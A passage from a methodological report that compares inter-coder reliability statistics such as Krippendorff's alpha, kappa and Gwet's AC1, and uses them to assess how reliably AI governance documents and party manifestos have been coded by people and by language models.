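The totals for each level are the same in both columns, yet the two versions of alpha rank the two pairs of coders differently for reliability. Ordinal alpha is the better choice for bindingness, because large mistakes distort a score based on ordered levels more than small ones do. Researchers should choose a version before they see the results, or they will be tempted to report whichever is higher.

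### Alpha and the kappas

Cohen's kappa, the statistic in the manifesto experiments, also corrects for chance, but it estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each code. Suppose the first coder said "binding" for all three provisions the coders disagreed on, and so used that code for seven of the ten provisions while the second used it for four. Chance agreement would be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, which gives a kappa of 0.44. If the first coder had said "binding" in only two of the three disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would fall to 0.40.

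So kappa is higher when the disagreements all go the same way, which Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990 as one of kappa's paradoxes. This is a drawback for measuring policy, because one-sided disagreements are the ones that shift a country's score. Alpha is 0.42 in both cases, so it isn't higher when disagreements are one-sided, but it can't be used to detect them either.

Fleiss's kappa works for more than two coders. Gwet (2008) explains in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that it extends Scott's pi, an older statistic that pools the coders' codes as alpha does.

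| Statistic | How chance works | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder draws from their own codes | 0.46 or 0.50 | 0.44 or 0.40 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Both draw from the pool, and each code goes back | 0.505 | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Both draw from the pool, and no code goes back | 0.479 | 0.42 |

The difference between alpha and Fleiss's kappa becomes negligible in large samples. With 1,000 provisions in the same proportions, they would agree to three decimal places.

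### Margins of error and the 0.80 rule

An alpha based on ten provisions is very imprecise. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, recommends estimating its margin of error by resampling. A computer randomly draws from the observed pairs of codes, allowing repeats, and recalculates alpha while keeping the expected disagreement fixed, which Krippendorff suggests doing 20,000 times.

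In the example with ten provisions, each split that the computer draws lowers alpha by about 0.19. A basic version of the procedure gives a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 1, which is so wide that the researcher learns almost nothing from it. With 100 provisions in the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 0.22 to 0.58. The procedure also estimates the probability that alpha is below a required minimum, which Krippendorff suggests setting at 0.80.

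The 0.8 threshold comes from a 1980 textbook, in which Krippendorff remarked that correlations between hand-coded variables in other people's research tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below that level. A later edition, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, describes 0.800 as the customary requirement and 0.667 as the lowest acceptable limit for tentative conclusions. Researchers in other fields then adopted both numbers as pass marks.

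Neither number follows from the formula. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, concludes that how much agreement is enough depends on what the data are for. The metaphor researchers cite an influential survey of agreement statistics, which suggests that a single cut-off is unlikely to suit every purpose and proposes 0.7 as a more reasonable goal for difficult questions of meaning. A goal of 0.7 may be sensible, but it is also a rule of thumb.

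The original argument was about correlations, which random errors weaken. A study of convergence compares levels, and for that purpose the same alpha can be harmless or ruinous. Suppose two coders read 200 provisions and disagree on 20:

| | Splits in both directions | Splits in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| First coder's "binding" share | 45% | 50% |
| Second coder's "binding" share | 45% | 40% |
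| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Suppose the first coder classifies ten percentage points more of the same law as binding rules than the second does. If the first coded a country's 2023 law and the second coded its 2026 law, the share of binding rules would appear to fall by ten points even if the law had not changed. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of which categories each coder chose, because alpha alone cannot distinguish this one-sided disagreement from disagreement that runs equally in both directions.

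### The dispute over rare codes

Many of the codes that matter most for AI safety are rare. Few laws mention loss of control over an AI system, for example, and those that do may mention it only once or twice. Suppose two coders look for it in 100 passages:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 4 | 4 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 88 |

They agree on 92 passages. Of their 200 codes, 16 are "yes" and 184 are "no", so alpha is:

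Dₒ = 8/100 = 0.08

Dₑ = (2 × 16 × 184) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.148

α = 1 − 0.08/0.148 ≈ 0.46

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-or-no code it uses p, the share of all codes that are "yes", which here is 0.08:

pₑ = 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.147

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) ≈ 0.91

By the usual standards, these coders' reliability is unacceptable on one statistic and excellent on the other, entirely because the two are calculated under different assumptions about chance agreement.

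Alpha is calculated as if both coders drew every code at random from the same pool, in which 8 percent are "yes". Two such coders would agree about 85 percent of the time, mostly on "no", so 92 percent agreement is only a modest improvement. Gwet instead assumes that coders know the answer for most passages and guess only when unsure. A guess is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so it produces agreement half the time. Gwet estimates how often coders guess with 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" codes. The estimate is higher when the codes are more evenly divided, because coders who guessed a lot would say "yes" nearly as often as "no". Here it is 29 percent of passages, so chance agreement is half that, or 0.147.

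Gwet argues from examples in which kappa-type statistics seem absurd. In one, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118 of them, or 94.4 percent. Scott's pi is −0.03, which would mean they agree less than expected by chance, while AC1 is 0.94. Feinstein and Cicchetti had described this pattern of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. Gwet also simulated raters with known rates of guessing, for a trait that 95 percent of people had. Kappa and pi underestimated the true reliability by 32 to 63 percent on average, while AC1 was never more than about 2 percent too low.

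The simulation is less decisive than it looks, because its raters behaved as AC1 assumes. They were always right unless they guessed, and their guesses were equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A tired coder looking for a rare code seems much more likely to guess "no". The example with 125 people can also be read differently. The raters agreed on 118 people, all of whom they said had the trait. But if the purpose was to find people without it, they failed completely, because one rater named two people, the other named five, and they named none of the same people.

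In a 2013 reply to critics of alpha, Krippendorff denied that such results are paradoxes. In his view, data in which nearly every code is the same contain little evidence that coders can tell units apart. In the extreme case, two coders both answer "no" for all 100 passages. The formula gives 1 − 0/0, and Krippendorff defines alpha as zero, while AC1 would be 1. The answers do not show whether the coders were careful or were unable to recognise the code at all.

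A simple test supports Krippendorff on this point. If two coders read nothing and each say "yes" to a random 8 percent of passages, they will agree about 85 percent of the time. Alpha will be close to zero, but AC1 will be about 0.83. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note this weakness of AC1 in *Multi-Label Agreement*, but they do not conclude that alpha is always better. In their example, aircraft engineers work through a checklist of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and two engineers who both leave a box empty have agreed about something important. The same is true of AI law if coders must answer "yes" or "no" to every question and it matters to the study that a country has no rule on a subject, but not if coders forgot the code existed.

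Alpha is also unstable for rare codes, because it depends on very few passages. If the second coder had said "yes" to just one more passage that the first coder marked, alpha would rise from 0.46 to 0.55. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same sensitivity when they recoded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three agreed on fiscal policy 88 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.73. They agreed slightly more often on commercial issues, a much rarer code, at 90 percent, but alpha was only 0.37.

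Coding more passages would help. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, an ATLAS.ti software manual, gives the rule of thumb that each code should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two coders each apply a code to 8 percent of passages at random, they will both apply it to 0.64 percent of passages, so the rule requires about 780 passages. A code that applies to half of the passages would need only 20.

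For most studies of AI safety rules, alpha is the more useful of the two statistics because these studies need coders who can find the rare provisions. But reporting agreement on "yes" and "no" separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed, is clearer than either statistic. In this example, when one coder says "yes", the other does so 50 percent of the time (8 of 16 codes). When one says "no", the other agrees 96 percent of the time. These coders are therefore good at recognising irrelevant passages but poor at recognising relevant ones.

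### Averages that hide the bad codes

A study with 20 codes has 20 alphas, but researchers often want to publish one figure. Suppose coders reach 70 percent agreement and an alpha of 0.42 on each of five codes, as the first pair did on "binding" and "voluntary". The other 15 codes concern matters that the laws never mention, so nobody applies them.

| Summary of all 20 codes | Result |
|---|---|
| Average agreement | 92.5% |
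| Average AC1 | 0.85 |
| Average alpha, with unused codes as zero | 0.11 |
| Average alpha, without the unused codes | 0.42 |

Only the last figure measures how well the coders did on the codes they used. The first two would rise further if the researchers added more irrelevant codes.

In Menzner and Leidner's data, three people labelled sentences from news articles with any of 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first person chose two types, the others chose two or three each, and none of the first person's choices matched anyone else's. Average agreement on that sentence was still 89 percent, because all three had left most of the 31 types unmarked.

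Pooling all the codes into one alpha avoids that problem but creates another. Menzner and Leidner show that the pooled alpha is an average of each code's alpha, weighted by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of passages the code applies to. A code that applies to half the passages therefore counts about 13 times as much as one that applies to 2 percent. If four common codes each have an alpha of 0.80 and a rare code, perhaps the one on loss of control, has an alpha of zero, the pooled alpha is still 0.78.

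The remedy is to publish alpha for every code and how often coders applied that code. At a minimum, a study should report the range alongside the average. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, does this, reporting an average AC1 of 0.83 and values from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes.

### Comparing sets of codes

In multi-label coding, two coders' sets of codes can partly match. Alpha can account for this if the researcher supplies a distance between sets, and common choices include Hamming distance and Jaccard distance. Hamming distance is the share of all codes in the codebook on which the two coders differ. Jaccard distance is the same share calculated only over the codes that at least one of them applied.

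Passonneau's MASI, short for Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items, multiplies the Jaccard index by a second factor. The factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in any other way, and 0 if they share nothing. One minus the result is the distance. The idea is that a coder who merely left something out disagrees less than one who chose something else. With a codebook of 20 codes, the distances look like this:

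| First coder | Second coder | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, reporting | Evaluation | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Evaluation, reporting | Evaluation, cybersecurity | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Evaluation | Reporting | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

Hamming distance is the same for the last two rows, although the coders in the last row chose no codes in common. Jaccard and MASI distances are larger for the last row.

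To turn a distance into alpha, the researcher treats each set as a single value and weights every disagreement by the distance. Suppose two coders read four provisions:

| Provision | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| 2 | Evaluation, reporting | Evaluation |
| 3 | Reporting | Reporting |
| 4 | Evaluation, reporting | Evaluation, reporting |

They differ only on provision 2, by a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so Dₒ is 0.5/4 = 0.125. The pool of eight sets contains "evaluation" alone three times, "reporting" alone twice, and both codes together three times. Drawing two sets from the pool can happen in 8 × 7 = 56 ways. In 18 of them one set is evaluation alone and the other has both codes, in 12 one is reporting alone and the other has both, and in 12 one is evaluation alone and the other reporting alone:

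Dₑ = (18 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.5 + 12 × 1) / 56 = 27/56 ≈ 0.48

α = 1 − 0.125/0.48 ≈ 0.74

Alpha is 0.71 with the MASI distance and 0.67 if any difference between sets counts as complete disagreement. The coding is the same in both cases, but the first value is well inside the "tentative" range and the second is at the bottom of it. Calculating alpha separately for each code is more informative. It is 1 for evaluation and 0.53 for reporting, so the researcher knows to rewrite the codebook entry for reporting.

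*The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (Krippendorff and Craggs, 2016) develops a version of alpha for texts that have several interpretations. A coder might think that a duty to "endeavour" to test a model could be binding or voluntary, and record both. Ordinary alpha accepts only one code, so the coder would have to choose, and the choice would count as a firm opinion. *Krippendorff's Alpha for Multi-Valued Data* (Drake, 2026) provides software for the new coefficient. The software distinguishes a coder who never read a passage from one who read it and found that no code applied. Researchers who code laws should record that difference whatever statistic they use, because a blank cell could mean either.

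### Disagreement about where units begin

All these calculations assume that the coders coded the same units. If they also decide where each duty begins and ends, they can disagree before they choose any code. Krippendorff extended alpha to this case with unitizing alpha, which treats the text as a continuous line and compares the stretches that each coder marked. A one-word difference in boundaries lowers alpha only slightly, while a duty that only one coder marked counts as a disagreement for its whole length.

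Unitizing alpha measures length, so it could give a missed one-line ban less weight than a missed page of procedure. Studies that use a law's own numbering as their units don't need it. If coders have to find separate duties within a provision, a study could use unitizing alpha or simply report how often two coders found the same duties.

### What happens after the threshold

A codebook that passes the threshold can still produce biased estimates, as Grimmer and colleagues warned. They don't object to agreement statistics or to efforts to improve agreement, but they argue that the remaining errors can't safely be ignored unless agreement is nearly perfect.

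Agreement between two coders sets a maximum for their average accuracy but no useful minimum. If they agree on a share a of the documents, their average accuracy can be at most (1 + a)/2, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. With 88 percent agreement, the maximum is 94 percent. But when a codebook has more than two categories, coders could agree on 88 percent of documents and be wrong about all of them.

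Redrafting a codebook can also raise agreement by replacing disagreements between coders with errors they all make. Suppose coders keep disagreeing about provisions that say companies "shall endeavour" to do something, and the team adds a rule to code them all as voluntary. Agreement will improve, but the codes will be wrong if courts treat such provisions as binding. If these provisions make up 20 percent of one country's rules and 5 percent of another's, the coding rule will then create a gap of 15 percentage points between countries whose laws are equally binding. Nakamura and colleagues make the same objection to putting every unclear text in the "no" category.

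Grimmer and colleagues propose reporting a range for each category's share instead of a single figure. Their example is a set of 121 news stories from a study of how the American press covered inequality. The two coders agreed on 88 percent of the stories and placed almost the same share, 12 and 11 percent, in the category for inequality. Even if the coders were as accurate as their agreement allows, the true share could be from 7 to 12 percent. If their average accuracy might have been as low as 70 percent, the range widens to between 0 and 16 percent. Neither range includes the uncertainty from having so few stories. When the researchers added it to the first range, which assumes the most accurate coders, the range became 0 to 19 percent.

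These ranges also assume, among other things, that each coder is equally accurate in every category. In a simulation that broke this assumption, the range contained the true share only 65 percent of the time. The assumption is doubtful for rare codes, since coders probably miss applicable codes more often than they assign inapplicable ones, so the ranges may be too narrow. Even so, they are wide enough to affect comparisons between countries. If coders of this quality found that safety testing was the subject of 11 percent of one country's 121 AI documents and 17 percent of another's, the researcher could not say which country gave it more attention.

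## How reliably have AI governance documents been coded so far?

Other researchers have reused both the codes and the documents in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted the codes to compare American and Chinese texts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to recode the documents for an online resource called the AI Governance Map.

| | AGORA, at its 2024 launch | US-China study | MIT AI Governance Map |
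|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 168, of which 140 were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them | 44, of which 30 were Chinese and 14 American | More than 1,000 from AGORA |
| Coding unit | Whole document | Passage | Whole document |
| Labels | 77 yes-or-no codes | Adapted AGORA codes, then a grade for overlap | Degree of coverage of each risk, plus sectors, actors and other features |
| Coders | An annotator and a validator | Researchers fluent in Chinese and English | A language model |
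| Published agreement | Average AC1 of 0.83 | None | Systematic validation unfinished |

### AGORA's reliability test

An AGORA annotator reads a law and decides whether each of the 77 codes applies anywhere in it. A validator then reads the same law, reviews the codes and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. Team members take turns in the two roles. This review probably removes many mistakes, but the validator can see the annotator's codes and so isn't an independent coder. The validator is likely to question a code that looks wrong, but could easily overlook one the annotator missed.

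Arnold and colleagues tested reliability by giving 21 documents to two pairs, each made up of an annotator and a validator. The pairs had no members in common, so comparing their results is a fair test of the finished codes that users download. It doesn't show how often the two members of a pair disagreed before they talked.

Arnold and colleagues report two measures of agreement between coders. Guilford's G averaged 91.4 out of 100, and the lowest figure for any code was 71.4. Gwet's AC1 averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.43 to 1.

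These figures probably have the wrong names. For a yes-or-no code, Guilford's G is:

G = 2pₒ − 1

Here pₒ is the share of documents on which the coders agree. G is calculated as if coders would agree half the time by chance. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is never more than half for such a code. AC1 therefore can't be lower than G, yet its published average is lower.

The published figures are consistent if those labelled G are plain percentages of agreement and those labelled AC1 are actually G. The lowest percentage, 71.4, would then mean agreement on 15 of the 21 documents, which gives a G of 2 × 15/21 − 1 = 0.43, the lowest value published as AC1. The averages also match, since 2 × 0.914 − 1 = 0.83.

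The two readings imply quite different things about the data. The table is based on the assumption that each pair applied an average of 10.2 codes per document, which was the average across AGORA in May 2024.

| | 91.4 is the percentage of agreement | 91.4 is G |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 91.4% | 95.7% |
| Codes both pairs apply to a document | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Codes only one pair applies | 6.6 | 3.3 |
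| Jaccard index of the two sets of codes | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Alpha, all codes pooled | 0.63 | 0.81 |

On the first and more likely reading, two trained teams coding the same law would each apply about ten codes, and about seven of them would match. A researcher who thought the two sets of codes came from different countries' laws would conclude that the laws overlapped by only about half.

### Why the share of positive codes matters

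AGORA's coders apply an average of 10.2 of the 77 codes, so about 13 percent of their decisions are "yes". They can therefore agree most of the time without finding the same provisions. Two coders who each answered "yes" at random 13 percent of the time would agree on 77 percent of decisions and reach an AC1 of 0.70.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their annual reports, contains an extreme example. It compared a language model's labels with reference labels for 474 passages. The model labelled 40 passages as describing harm from AI, but none of the 474 did. It agreed with the reference labels on the other 434 passages, or 92 percent of the total, which gives an AC1 of 0.91 and an alpha of −0.04.

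Human coders produce a milder version of this pattern. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three people recoded texts from earlier political science studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, and raw agreement was above 85 percent but alpha was below 0.45. The three coders had no training, so AGORA's teams probably do better.

For AGORA, it would be more useful to publish alpha for each code and how often the second pair applied a code when the first pair did. But 21 documents are too few for this, because the average code applies to fewer than three of them. A rule of thumb is that a test should yield at least five agreements by chance. For a code that applies to 13 percent of documents, that takes about 285 documents, and AGORA had only 168 fully annotated documents when it opened.

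### What the test leaves out

The Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs AGORA, says its coders now divide most documents into segments and tag each segment separately, though they still tag a minority of documents as a whole. The 2024 figures predate this change, so they don't show how reliable the segment tags are.

A smaller share of coding decisions is positive when coders tag segments rather than whole documents. Suppose a law has 20 segments and 10 of the 77 codes apply to it, each in two segments. If coders treat the law as one unit, 10 of their 77 decisions, or 13 percent, are positive. If they tag each segment, 20 of their 1,540 decisions, or 1.3 percent, are positive.

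Small errors also add up, because a document receives every tag given to any of its segments. If coders wrongly apply a tag to 1 percent of segments, a law with 20 segments has an 18 percent chance of receiving that tag in error. A researcher who compares older documents tagged as a whole with newer ones tagged by segment could mistake these extra tags for a change in the law.

The test also can't show how well the codes work outside the United States. It covered several jurisdictions, but with so few documents it can't have included many from any one country. Arnold and colleagues were confident that the scheme would suit other countries' documents, but wrote that they had yet to test this fully. The archive still leans towards recent American law, and its staff collect foreign documents only on an ad hoc basis.

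Some codes are too broad for a study of safety duties, however consistently coders apply them. AGORA's "Evaluation" code covers documents that require or encourage systematic evaluation of AI systems. The codebook's sample passage directs the US Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives and metrics for using AI in military systems. A compulsory test for dangerous capabilities would get the same code.

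### Two comparisons between countries

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 430 quotations from their 44 documents and coded each for the risks and governance methods it mentioned. They then graded how far the two countries' texts agreed on each subject. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed agreement, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence showed different views. They graded only four subjects "strong": transparency towards users, reliability, using AI to improve safety, and bringing interested groups together.

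The researchers chose not to calculate agreement statistics because they regard this kind of coding as interpretive. Instead, coders referred uncertain cases to the team, and an editor checked samples. Two authors independently graded each case of overlap, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

When researchers discuss their disagreements, the agreed grade may well be better than either person's first attempt, since someone who knows how a Chinese ministry uses a term can correct a colleague's misreading. But the team can still publish how many disagreements there were. Two authors had already graded the cases separately, so a small table of their first grades would have been enough.

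Without it, readers can't tell how reliable the distinction between "strong" and "moderate" is. On dangerous capabilities, for example, Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some common ground on cyberattacks, and little Chinese attention to AI that manipulates people. They graded the whole subject "moderate", but another pair of coders might have weighted the parts differently.

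It is also unclear how often coders missed relevant passages, and checking the quotations in the dataset can't reveal this. A missed passage can make a country look indifferent to a risk. Results can also depend on which draft is coded. A Chinese standard-setting committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in one 2024 text and removed the reference from a later draft.

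The study describes similarity among documents collected in April 2024, so it can't show whether the two countries were growing more alike. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, address that question directly by coding the goals, approaches and principles in 74 national AI strategies and charting the codes over time. They developed the codes from the strategies and looked for underlying meaning as well as explicit wording.

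They report near-complete convergence on supporting AI research (71 of the 74 strategies) and on the ethical use of AI (68). But their definition of convergence includes policies that are alike as well as those that become more alike. They also describe the earliest strategies, from 2017 to 2019, as already focused on research funding, skills and broad ethical commitments. If so, the strategies were similar in these respects from the start. More countries adopted strategies over the period, which is a kind of convergence, but a different kind from existing strategies becoming more alike.

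Codes this common also make reliability hard to judge. If two coders each assigned the research code to 71 of the 74 strategies at random, they would agree on about 92 percent of the strategies on average. To show that they could recognise a strategy that doesn't support research, they would have to agree on which three are the exceptions.

### One language model and a thousand documents

The MIT map grew out of a pilot by Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that took part in the pilot, reports that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 AGORA documents. An April 2026 update, listed by CSET as *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended this to more than 1,000 documents.

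Six documents are enough to rule out a very poor model, but not to show that a model is reliable on a particular code. A model that coded all six correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 39 percent on that code, at 95 percent confidence. Picking the best of five models on the same six documents also favours whichever model happened to suit them.

The update to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* replaced a five-point scale with three levels, "no coverage", "minimal coverage" and "good coverage", according to a summary by learnbydoingwithsteven. The team considered the shorter scale more reliable, and also rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident. These changes were sensible, but a difference between the 2025 and 2026 scores may reflect the new scale or prompts, so showing a trend would require scoring all the documents by the same method.

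The MIT team warns that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents with governance-related language, and that its scores show broad patterns, not precise measurements. The clearest case is "governance failure", a risk in the team's classification that the model was apt to find in documents that used general terms such as "risk management". Governance failure ranked as the most-covered risk in the pilot. According to a note now in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model doesn't interpret the category well enough for that finding to be reliable. Another page of the map still lists governance failure among the most-covered risks, with only the general warning.

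Some of the map's policy conclusions depend on codes with known problems. The team observes that documents mention risks most often when discussing the deployment, operation and monitoring of AI systems, and less often when discussing data collection. It concludes that governments should pay more attention to the early stages of development. But according to the summary of the April update, the model confused deployment with operation and monitoring, and often applied both labels too widely. Confusing the two later stages wouldn't affect the conclusion, but applying them too widely could exaggerate the gap between early and late stages.

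In its last published account, the team said that a systematic validation study was still under way and that it was doing spot checks in the meantime. For now, the best support for the map's broad findings comes from a separate study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), which scored 21 prominent documents by hand against 29 types of risk and found that they hardly addressed economic and social risks. The MIT model's results also showed little coverage of economic risks and of the concentration of power. Franklin worked alone and reported no check by a second coder, but it is reassuring that such different methods led to a similar conclusion.

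Franklin's scale is also better suited to comparing rules. A document scores 0 if it ignores a risk, 1 if it mentions the risk, 2 if it includes some measures against it, and 3 if it also provides for enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

### When a model proposes and a person checks

Several research teams now have a language model suggest codes, which people then accept or correct. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 49 documents from 19 American states. In an open-ended first pass, GPT-5.4 suggested 8,589 codes. Researchers checked them against the documents and resolved 77 unclear cases, and the final dataset still contained all 8,589. The model may have made no suggestion bad enough to reject, or the reviewers may have been reluctant to reject plausible ones, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

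Two researchers also each coded ten randomly chosen documents for five broad themes. Their 100 yes-or-no answers matched the model's 97 times, with a kappa of 0.81. These figures imply that about 91 of every 100 answers were the same, either "yes" or "no". Three mismatches are therefore a lot relative to the roughly nine answers of the rarer kind. Gaikwad and colleagues rightly present the result as a check on the model, not as agreement between human coders, and add that measuring how many codes the model missed would require a separate test.

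People, rather than the model, also decided the hardest legal question, which was whether each document was in force and whether it gave an individual a right or only placed a duty on a government agency. The model's counts could not have settled this because, as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, an advisory report that names many harms could score higher than a bill that gives victims a remedy.

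*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. Claude Opus found relevant provisions and proposed codes, and a researcher checked every provision against the original text. Two researchers had to approve any record flagged as low-confidence. The dataset includes each provision in its original language so others can recode it.

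The confidence flag is the weak point because it determines which records get a second reader. If the model and the first researcher were both confident in a wrong answer, no second reader would check it. Having someone code a random sample of high-confidence records without seeing the proposed answers would show how common such errors are. The codebook had also reached version 14.5, so anyone measuring change over time would need to know that the team had applied the same version to every record.

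*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of AI rules at 20 Australian universities, includes an independent check of this kind. A researcher coded 300 rows of data with help from an AI agent, and a second person then coded 75 of them without AI. The two coders disagreed 32 times, so if each disagreement concerned a different row, they agreed on only 57 percent of the sample. After comparing the answers, the team recorded how it judged each disagreement but left the original dataset unchanged. This is good practice, because correcting only the sampled rows would have made them more accurate than the other 225 and no longer representative of them.

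### Agreement on separate questions

Researchers can't tell from a single agreement figure which part of a codebook needs work. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), a project that converts AI policies into rules a computer can check, reports agreement separately for several questions. Two people independently coded passages from five sources, which yielded 427 rules, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

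| Question | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage contain a rule? | Kappa | 0.83 |
| Can the rule be tested? | Kappa | 0.76 |
| What hazard does it address? | Kappa | 0.64 |
| Who does it apply to? | Alpha | 0.63 |

The coders first practised on 30 passages, and the team revised instructions that caused frequent disagreement. Later, 5 percent of the passages each coder received had known answers, and the coders couldn't tell which ones, so the team could notice if someone's interpretation of the rules was drifting. A study that codes laws from several years would benefit from the same precaution, because drift in the coding can look like a change in policy.

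The coders were good at recognising rules but much less consistent about whom the rules bound, where the alpha of 0.63 is below even Krippendorff's customary minimum for tentative conclusions. This is a serious weakness for a study of convergence. Two countries may both require safety tests, but if one law binds every company that uses AI and the other binds only a few large developers, most companies face very different duties. A coder who misread whom either law covered could make the two look the same.

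## Do LLM coders repeat the errors of human manifesto coders?

Several projects that code AI governance documents already use language models for part of the work, but they have checked the models on only a few documents. Manifestos allow a far larger test because people have already coded millions of their sentences. Two large experiments published in late 2026 have results that seem to conflict. In one, even the best model matched the human coder's code less than half the time. In the other, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

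### Matching the Manifesto Project's codes

Li and Fang built the larger test, a multilingual benchmark called ManifestoBench, from 150,000 quasi-sentences in 513 manifestos. Four cheap models coded every quasi-sentence, and those four plus a stronger model from each of the same companies coded a shared sample of 30,000. Li and Fang counted an answer as correct if it matched the code in the Manifesto Project's data.

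| Model | Correct code | Correct domain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.3% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 34.1% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31.9% | 56.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 30.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen Flash | 30.7% | 54.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.9% | 38.1% |

A coder who gave every quasi-sentence the same code would be right about 3 percent of the time at best, so the models did much better than guessing. But all eight models identified the general subject far more often than the exact code. The gap was widest for economic policy, at 28 to 46 percentage points.

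Telling the four cheap models the correct domain and listing only its codes raised their accuracy by 21 to 29 points, to between 50 and 55 percent. Telling them the domain but still listing all 56 codes raised accuracy to only 42 to 50 percent, so part of the gain came from having fewer codes to choose from. Always picking the domain's most common code would have scored 23 percent.

Many of the mistakes follow a pattern. The most common one, for all eight models, was to code statements that the project had placed in "Anti-Growth Economy: Positive" as "Environmental Protection". The stronger GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, though more accurate overall, did this with 60 to 64 percent of such statements, compared with 38 to 51 percent for their cheaper counterparts.

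Models also tended to code general statements about equality as welfare expansion (Qwen3.8 Max did this for 21 percent of such statements) and incentives for companies as market regulation (27 percent for Qwen Flash). These errors affect the left-right scale differently. RILE counts neither the anti-growth nor the environmental category, so confusing them leaves a party's score unchanged. It doesn't count equality either, but it counts welfare expansion as left-wing, so confusing equality with welfare expansion shifts the score to the left. Coding incentives as regulation shifts the score twice as far per statement, because a right-wing statement is counted as left-wing. In a manifesto of 1,000 quasi-sentences with 40 about incentives, Qwen Flash's error rate would lower the score by about two points.

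An error can even make a score more believable. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 31 percent of the statements in "Political Authority", which counts as a right-wing category, as having no political content. "Political Authority" is one of the two categories that made Britain's centrist Alliance look right-wing in Volkens's training text. A model that missed some of the "Political Authority" statements in that text would place the Alliance closer to the centre while applying the codebook less accurately.

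ManifestoBERTa, which the Manifesto Project released in 2023, was trained on sentences the project's coders had already coded, and it does better than the cheap models. Li and Fang tested it on 51,716 quasi-sentences from 160 manifestos, after removing any manifestos or sentences that were in its training data. It assigned the correct code to 51.9 percent and the correct domain to 67.9 percent. The best of the cheap models scored 33.7 percent on the same sentences. The stronger models were not tested on them, so this result does not show that ManifestoBERTa would beat Gemini 3.8 Flash.

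All these figures come from one way of using the models. The short prompt left out the codes' full definitions, although attaching the whole handbook did not seem to help in early trials. The models also received each quasi-sentence without context, while the human coder had the whole manifesto. Other settings could improve some models' accuracy. When Li and Fang let Mistral Small reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 21 to 35 percent, above the larger Mistral Medium's 31 percent. The sample deliberately includes many examples of rare codes, so the results do not show how accurate a model would be on an ordinary manifesto.

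The reference labels are a bigger problem because most come from a single coder, and in the 2011 experiment trained volunteers matched the master coding only 47 to 60 percent of the time. If 70 percent of the reference labels were correct, a model that applied the codebook perfectly would score 70 percent. Some of the models' apparent errors must therefore be the coders' errors, but ManifestoBench cannot show how many.

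### Matching a fresh human coder

Nakamura and colleagues had three people recode texts from 14 political science studies rather than treat the old labels as the truth. Thirteen models answered the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was about taxes, using the same written instructions. The people did not discuss difficult cases, so they had no information that the models lacked.

| Average alpha | Seven questions with higher human agreement | Seven questions with lower human agreement |
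|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between people and models, except the oldest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

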